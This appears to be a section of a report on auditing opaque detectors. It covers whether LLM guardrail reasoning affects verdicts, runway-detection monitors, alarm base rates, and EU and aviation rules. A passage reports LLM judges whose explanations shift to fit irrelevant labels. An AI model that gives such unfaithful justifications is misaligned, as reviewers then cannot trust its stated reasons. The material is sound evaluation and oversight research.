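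*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that detectors that write out their reasoning are generally not tested for whether the reasoning affects the verdict. Some newer work has tested this. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a detector wrote its reasoning for the same request five times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and only 2.5% of the verdicts on text changed. The length of the reasoning had almost no correlation with whether the verdict was correct (−0.03). *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) also reports that new reasoning almost never changed a verdict, and that training the same model to write out its reasoning didn't improve its accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

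These results don't quite prove that the reasoning has no effect on the detector's verdict. A competent lawyer who explained the same easy case five times would use different words and reach the same conclusion each time, but the argument might still be what convinced her. A researcher could test whether the reasoning matters by replacing it with an argument for the opposite verdict and checking whether the detector changes its verdict.

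*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also reports that a probe can predict the detector's verdict from its activations before the detector writes its first word. If so, the written reasoning probably adds little to the verdict, at least for text. For images, the detector that reasons had an advantage.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a different test, in which language models were asked to compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older program, and to explain their choice. The summaries stayed the same in every run, but they had either no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, or an impressive but meaningless badge.

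A judge that relies only on the text should give the same verdict and much the same explanation when the labels change. Tapwal and colleagues report that changing the labels substantially affected both. They also measured how much the explanation changed when the verdict did not, which is a useful check because comparing verdicts alone would miss explanations that shift to fit the label.

To remedy this, they make the judge first write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source document. The judge can't edit these notes later and has to base its scores and choice on them. This made the judges much less sensitive to labels. But the test can only expose some false reasons, not confirm that the rest are true, because a judge could ignore every label and still give a reason unrelated to its choice.

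The same test would be harder to run on harmful requests. If a user claims to be a security researcher, it may be reasonable for a detector to use that claim, so whoever runs the test would have to find labels that clearly shouldn't matter.

Two other proposals make a detector's reasons easier to check against the policy or the request. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that a reason should apply the written policy correctly and that the verdict should follow from the reason. If the reason states that "pick this lock" breaks a rule against helping with break-ins, but the verdict is "safe", a reviewer can see the contradiction. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* has its detector name the phrases in the request that support the verdict. A reviewer could delete those phrases and run the detector again, which is the same kind of check as blurring the fur in the collie photograph.

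*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) tries to describe everything a judge does, rather than a single verdict. It turns a judge's behaviour on a harm detection task into a short set of rules and checks them against individual cases. It also reports a user study, which few works on detectors do. The rules matched the judge closely, but people struggled to understand them. Participants understood only marginally more than with a simpler method, but they rated the explanations as significantly more useful. This is a little worrying, because people may trust an explanation more without understanding the judge much better.

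A written reason can be useful even if it didn't produce the verdict, as defenders of post-hoc explanation argue, because the reviewer can check it against the request. Such a check helps only with requests the detector flags, since a harmful request that gets a low score usually doesn't reach a reviewer.

Developers may choose a detector for its speed, regardless of this argument. In the tests on text and images, a detector that gave only a label was about a hundred times faster than one that wrote out its reasoning. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a compromise in which a detector learns from written reasons and then gradually moves the steps into its hidden activations. In use, it writes only the verdict, so the reviewer has a label and the text of the request, much as with a probe.

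## Auditing a detector that cannot be read: the case of runway detection

An auditor who can't read a detector can still run it on inputs with known answers and count its mistakes. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors this way on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. None of the monitors is a neural network, but the tests use only the monitors' verdicts, so an auditor could test a detector network the same way.

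The aircraft would calculate its position from where the runway appears in the image, so the network has to draw its box accurately. To judge a box, Dario and colleagues take the area where it overlaps the true box and divide it by the total area the two boxes cover. They accept the box only if the result reaches 0.7. If both boxes are the same size and 100 pixels wide, and the network's box is 10 pixels too far to the right, the result is 90/110 = 0.82. If it is 20 pixels too far, the result is 80/120 = 0.67 and the answer counts as wrong. A missed runway also counts as an error.

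### Three kinds of monitor

The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft is in a situation the network was designed for. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and must not roll more than 10 degrees to either side. Three other angles have similar limits. All these values would come from navigation sensors, not the camera. The written conditions also require clear daylight, but the monitor doesn't check this because the data set has no weather records.

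The image monitor looks for images that are unlike the training data. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy, which is high when pixel values vary a lot. It rejects an image if any of these four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

The box monitor applies Henzinger and colleagues' method to the activations just before the output, for each runway the network reports. It is meant to find images that the network handles badly, whether or not they look unusual.

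Many researchers would call both the image monitor and the box monitor out-of-distribution detectors. Dario and colleagues use that term only for monitors that examine the input alone. They argue that an unusual activation may come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and the alarm doesn't show which. An alarm from the image monitor is less ambiguous, but the network may have processed the unusual image correctly.

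### Results on ordinary images

The researchers used the Google Earth Studio images from LARD, a public data set for runway detection. About 36% of the 12,212 training images broke the limits on position and angle, so the researchers removed them before training. The test set has 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training data, and it includes images that break the limits.

The paper reports three measures, each a share of all test images. *Safety gain* is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. *Residual hazard* is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. *Availability cost* is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's figures.

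| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22.8% | 20.5% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48.0% | 40.8% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors. Out of some 447 errors, the operating-conditions monitor caught about ten more than random rejection would have, and the image monitor caught about five more. Differences that small could be due to chance. The box monitor caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

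The comparison is a little unfair to the operating-conditions monitor, which is meant to keep the network within agreed limits. A pilot shouldn't rely on the network outside those limits, even if it happens to be right. But an auditor who saw only the safety gains would think the three monitors were about equally good at finding errors.

Dario and colleagues also take it as evidence that two monitors complement each other when their gains nearly add up in combined use. But the gains of two monitors that rejected images randomly and independently would add up about as well. The figures therefore show that the monitors mostly reject different images, but not that they find different kinds of error.

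With all three in use, the system rejected 39% of the images the network got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

### Images with added faults

The researchers then altered every test image in 15 ways, applying brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise at three strengths each. The operating-conditions monitor can't detect any of these changes, because they don't affect the aircraft's position or angles.

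With strong noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the image monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. With light noise, the network still got 68% right, but the monitor rejected 99.8% of the images. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such faults are rare. That may be true of a broken camera, but light noise could last for a whole approach, and the crew would then lose a system that was still right on most images.

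The image monitor did much worse on images altered to look as if seen through frosted glass. At medium strength, the network's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, about the same share as for unaltered images. It caught only about 15% of the errors.

If the researchers had left out the frosted-glass effect, an auditor could easily have concluded that the image monitor works on damaged images in general, because it caught at least 96% of the errors for the strongest version of each of the other four effects. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, say that a monitor's tests should cover every threat that a safety analysis identifies, because its performance can vary from one threat to another. The runway results support this, but they also show that the tests can mislead an auditor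 if the analysis misses a threat.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring as an extension of testing, needed because nobody can test a learned system in every situation. The same limit applies to learned monitors. A second survey, *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), concludes that no single monitor covers all the risks and lists explainability among the priorities for future monitors.

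The tests also don't show why a monitor raised a particular alarm. With the image monitor, an engineer can look up which of the four properties was outside its range. If the monitor were a neural network, an engineer could tell from the same results that noise triggers it, but not whether it responds to noise in general or to a quirk of the software that added it.

An auditor can narrow this down by changing one property at a time. For example, brightening an image in small steps shows how bright it must be to set off the alarm. This gives a reliable answer for one image and one property, but there are soon too many combinations of properties to test. Five properties at ten levels each make 100,000 versions of a single image.

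### Whether to believe an alarm

Suppose a detector has a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and one run in 10,000 has a fault. In a million runs there are 100 faults, and the detector catches 98 of them. It also raises 0.004 × 999,900 ≈ 4,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

98 / (98 + 4,000) ≈ 2.4%

or about one in 42.

The alarm is still informative, because it is 98/0.4 = 245 times as likely in a faulty run as in a normal one. It raises the probability of a fault from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 42. But a pilot who abandoned a landing at every alarm would nearly always do so unnecessarily, and would probably start to ignore the alarms. The pilot needs another reason to believe a particular alarm.

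A second alarm from an independent check is one possible reason to believe the first. If another detector has the same rates and also raises an alarm, the odds of a real fault rise by a further factor of 245, and its probability reaches about 86%. However, requiring both alarms means that only 96% of faults are caught. During a landing, the check might compare the position calculated from the image with the position from satellite navigation.

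The 86% result depends on the detectors raising false alarms independently. If both are sensitive to the same harmless glare, they will often raise false alarms together, and the second detector adds little. An auditor can check for this without reading either detector, by counting how often both raise an alarm on the same normal run. If the detectors are independent, that should happen in about 16 of every million normal runs.

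An explanation could also help the pilot judge whether an alarm is real. If an alarm comes with the message that the image is brighter than 99% of the training images, the pilot can look out of the window and see whether the sun is shining into the camera. Without an explanation, the pilot knows only that about one alarm in 42 is real.

### How many faults a test needs

An auditor might want to be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than one fault in 10,000. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent faults without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.0001, this chance falls to 5% when

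*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

so the auditor needs about 30,000 faults and not a single miss. If the detector misses one, the auditor has to test about 47,400 faults in all to support the same claim.

At the error rates of 1% to 3% that Geissler and colleagues found for random bit flips, 30,000 real errors would take between one and three million flips, which a computer can produce. Collecting natural errors is far harder. If the runway network were wrong on 1% of landings, the auditor would need records of three million landings, and somebody would have to check the network's answer on each of them.

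The test cases must also be independent. The 33,180 altered runway images are all versions of the same 2,212 images, which show only 79 runways. Dario and colleagues kept all the images of a runway together when they divided the training data, because such images are too similar to treat as separate cases. If a monitor tends to catch or miss all the errors on a runway together, the images provide little more evidence than 79 independent cases would. Even if the monitor missed none of those 79, the auditor could be 95% confident only that the miss rate was below 3.7%.

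The calculation also assumes that the faults in the test resemble those in service. A test with thirty thousand single bit flips doesn't measure whether the detector would catch a cracked lens. The assumption fails for attacks, because an attacker searches for a perturbation that the detector misses rather than choosing one at random. Ferreira and colleagues say that adversarial inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors and that detecting them requires separate monitors.

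### When the network and the detector fail together

The most dangerous case is an error that the detector misses. If the network is wrong in 1% of runs and the detector misses 2% of those errors, 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of runs fail unnoticed, or one in 5,000. This figure holds only if the detector also misses 2% of the errors that occur in service.

Suppose instead that nine in ten errors in service are like those in the test, but one in ten happens in fog, where the detector misses half. The overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, and about one run in 1,470 fails unnoticed. An auditor who relied on the published 2%, which is accurate for the test, would underestimate the miss rate in service by a factor of more than three.

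Something similar happened to the box monitor when the researchers added noise.

| Noise | Network's error rate | Errors the box monitor caught | Images that failed unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.8% | 16.2% |
| Light | 31.9% | 12.2% | 28.0% |
| Medium | 60.0% | 6.2% | 56.3% |
| Strong | 81.6% | 5.8% | 76.9% |

As the network got worse, the monitor caught a smaller share of its errors. An auditor who had tested the monitor only on clean images would have expected the network to fail unnoticed on 65% of the images with strong noise, but it did so on 77%.

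Dario and colleagues explain that monitors of this kind depend on the network's processing, so whatever disturbs the network can disturb the monitor too. The box monitor's design suggests a more specific reason, because it checks the activations for each runway the network reports. If noise hides the runway completely, the monitor may have nothing to check.

The pattern varies by fault. Brightening the images raised the share of errors that the box monitor caught from 20% to 34%. It would have been hard to predict from the monitor's rules that brightness would help it and noise would hurt it, but testing each fault shows this directly. Residual hazard is a useful measure here because it counts the errors that both the network and the monitor let through.

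Dario and colleagues suggest running the image monitor first, so that the box monitor checks only images that look normal. This works well for noise, which the image monitor always detects, but with the frosted-glass effect at medium strength, the two monitors together caught only 29% of the errors.

Separate sensors also help. A monitor that uses satellite navigation can't fail because of a dirty camera lens, though it can't detect the dirty lens from position alone. By contrast, a detector network that reads the monitored network's activations receives plenty of information about what that network is doing, but all of it comes through the same camera and early layers.

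### Can reliability replace understanding?

Geissler and colleagues claim that people who distrust an opaque perception system will distrust an opaque monitor too, but they give no evidence from users. The pilots' association ECA does take that position in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, where it rejects black-box systems as unsuitable in aviation when nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. That is an organisation's policy, however, and individual pilots might behave differently in the cockpit.

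Research in medicine suggests that explanation may matter less to users than this. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) mentions a few qualitative studies in which patients' reasons for accepting medical AI included reliability, properly trained doctors and a doctor who stays involved in the decision. Too much trust may be a greater danger than distrust. A reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), describes people's tendency to trust algorithms too much, known as automation complacency, as well documented.

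None of this evidence concerns fault detectors, so it doesn't settle how drivers or pilots would react to one. A study could give pilots in a simulator the same alarms with and without a stated reason, and record how often they acted on real alarms and ignored false ones. That would be more useful than asking whether they trusted the monitor, because trust is only good if it matches how often the monitor is right.

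Durán and Jongsma think that reliability can justify trust without an explanation. Under their view, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing an opaque detector's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results depend on quirks of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

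They also argue that with an explanation, users often just have to trust the program that produced it instead of the detector. The rebuilding network behind the concept-based explanations is an example. This objection doesn't apply to a small decision tree, because the tree is itself the detector and needs no second program to explain it.

Véliz and colleagues notice a tension in Durán and Jongsma's article, which says that trust doesn't require transparency but also calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. *Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) presents reliabilism as an alternative that doesn't require anyone to inspect the algorithm's internals. This clarifies their position but doesn't explain why they had called transparency necessary.

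The stronger objection is that reliability may not last. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that learns to predict severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Its predictions are right until the factory closes, and then it recommends surgery that patients don't need. Nobody can easily see the mistake afterwards, because once surgeons have removed a tumour, they can't observe whether it would have done harm.

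A change of camera or an update to the monitored network could likewise make a detector unreliable without anyone noticing. In the GraphRectify experiments on adversarial images, a detector moved to a new classifier did worse than guessing. Durán and Jongsma partly anticipate the objection, since they accept that a system's reliability can differ from one hospital to another. In their reply to the commentaries, they add that the list of evidence can be extended and that doctors must be able to judge whether a system's inputs and outputs are reasonable.

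Their four kinds of evidence suit some parts of a fault detector better than others. Engineers can flip bits in a network and know exactly what the detector should report, which is a better check than is available in most of medicine. A record of past success is much harder to build. Faults are rare, and nothing reports a silent error that the detector misses, so the record may look perfect because nobody has found the failures. A carmaker could partly correct for this by storing a random sample of runs that raised no alarm and checking them later on other hardware.

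The detector with a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% gives the right verdict in 99.6% of runs, so it easily meets the condition of being right most of the time. But faults occur in only 0.01% of runs, so a pilot who believes one of its alarms will be wrong about 41 times out of 42. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99% of runs. A reliabilist can reply that whether the pilot is justified in believing an alarm depends on how often alarms are correct, not on how often all verdicts are, and this seems right. If so, the auditor has to know how common faults are in service as well as how the detector did in tests.

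Even a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, though they all accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe. Similarly, a pilot told there is a 2.4% chance of a fault might abandon the landing if there is plenty of fuel and height, and continue if there isn't. An explanation might help the pilot decide even if it didn't make the detector more reliable, because the pilot could still land by eye if the problem was a fault in the image network, but not if it was fog.

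### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and Articles 13 to 15 bear most directly on detectors. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may become dangerous. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, notice abnormal behaviour and stop the system. It also names the risk of relying on the system too much. Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

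These duties concern the system as a whole. None of the three articles requires a company to add a detector network, or to use a detector that people can read. Article 15 says that backup or fail-safe plans may make a system robust, and a detector that triggers a fallback would fit that description. It also calls for measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, which could include a detector like the one Metzen and colleagues built. A detector could also help with Article 14 by alerting the person in charge, although a score alone would do little to help that person interpret the output.

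*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the start of the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already covered by EU safety law.

Even then, the articles won't apply directly to aircraft. Lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules on AI, and much the same applies to cars. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI for this purpose. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that work alongside them. A further proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

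Dario and colleagues start from the definition of operating conditions in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. These are the conditions in which an AI component is designed to work, such as places, weather and times of day. They say the agency also stresses the need to monitor for out-of-distribution inputs. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean, also discusses such inputs as part of the safety assessment and considers runtime monitoring for a network that spots other aircraft.

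Aviation guidance comes closer than the AI Act to describing what a monitor should do. Someone must first define the system's operating conditions, which the monitor can then check. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that EASA bases its approach on such definitions but gives developers no further guidance on how to write them. Auditors need these definitions too, because a test of 30,000 cases means little if nobody has agreed which conditions the cases should come from. Over a third of the images in the LARD training set fell outside the conditions that Dario and colleagues had set.

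For cars, the relevant specification is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, design errors or random hardware errors in AI components, including both misread images and flipped bits. Because the specification starts from the behaviour of the whole vehicle, a carmaker has to show what happens after an alarm as well as how often the detector raises one. Even a detector that catches every fault cannot prevent a crash if the car needs five seconds to brake after the alarm and has only two.

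Some rules may also apply to the detector itself. The AI Act as adopted defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A detector network that decides when a machine must stop seems to fit this definition, so its maker may have to state its accuracy and limits separately. Article 15 requires the relevant measures of accuracy but doesn't specify which ones. A maker could therefore report that a detector is right in 99.6% of runs. An auditor would have to ask for the false-alarm rate and the expected number of faults to find out that only one alarm in 42 is real.
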